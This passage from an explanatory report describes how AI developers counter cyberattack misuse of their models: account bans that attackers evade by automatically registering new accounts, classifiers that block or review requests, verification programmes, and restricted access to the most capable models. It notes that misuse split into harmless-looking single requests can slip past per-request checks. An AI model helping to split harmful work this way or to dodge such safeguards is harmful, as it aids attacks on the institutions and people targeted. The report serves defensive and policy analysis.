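Developers respond to misuse mainly by banning accounts. A ban cuts off the operator's access to the model, but the operator keeps the plan, any stolen data and their own skills. Google has found attackers using automated systems to register and replace accounts, so some can return quickly. A ban is likely to hurt most when the operator has no easy substitute for the model.

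Developers also use classifiers, programs that check for signs of misuse and can block a request or send it for review. Guru and colleagues said that Anthropic had updated its classifiers to catch the behaviour of its highest-risk users, and was working on ways to detect agents that carry out many stages of an attack. On its most capable models, Anthropic automatically blocks requests for activities such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Classifiers that check a sequence of actions suit human-directed misuse better than those that check one request at a time, since each request may look harmless on its own.

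Some work, such as testing whether a flaw is real, is useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic now sends higher-risk requests for such work through a verification programme, so that confirmed security professionals can keep using its models for it. Its most powerful models have faced tighter limits. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to only a few organisations, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls differential access. Anthropic found no malicious use of its Mythos or Fable models in the cyber cases it published that September. It credits the models' safeguards, though restricted access may explain the result for Mythos equally well.

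Developers share intelligence because none of them sees a whole operation. OpenAI and Anthropic pass technical indicators to industry partners, and Anthropic also shares its findings with governments. Sharing can connect accounts at different companies, but it can't reveal what an attacker does with a downloaded model.

That is one reason Kapoor and Narayanan would put less weight on restricting models. They think downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions mostly gain time. They want governments to use that time to help schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies find and fix their own weaknesses. These measures work whether the plan comes from a person or a model, but they require money and cooperation from many institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has been slow to provide either.
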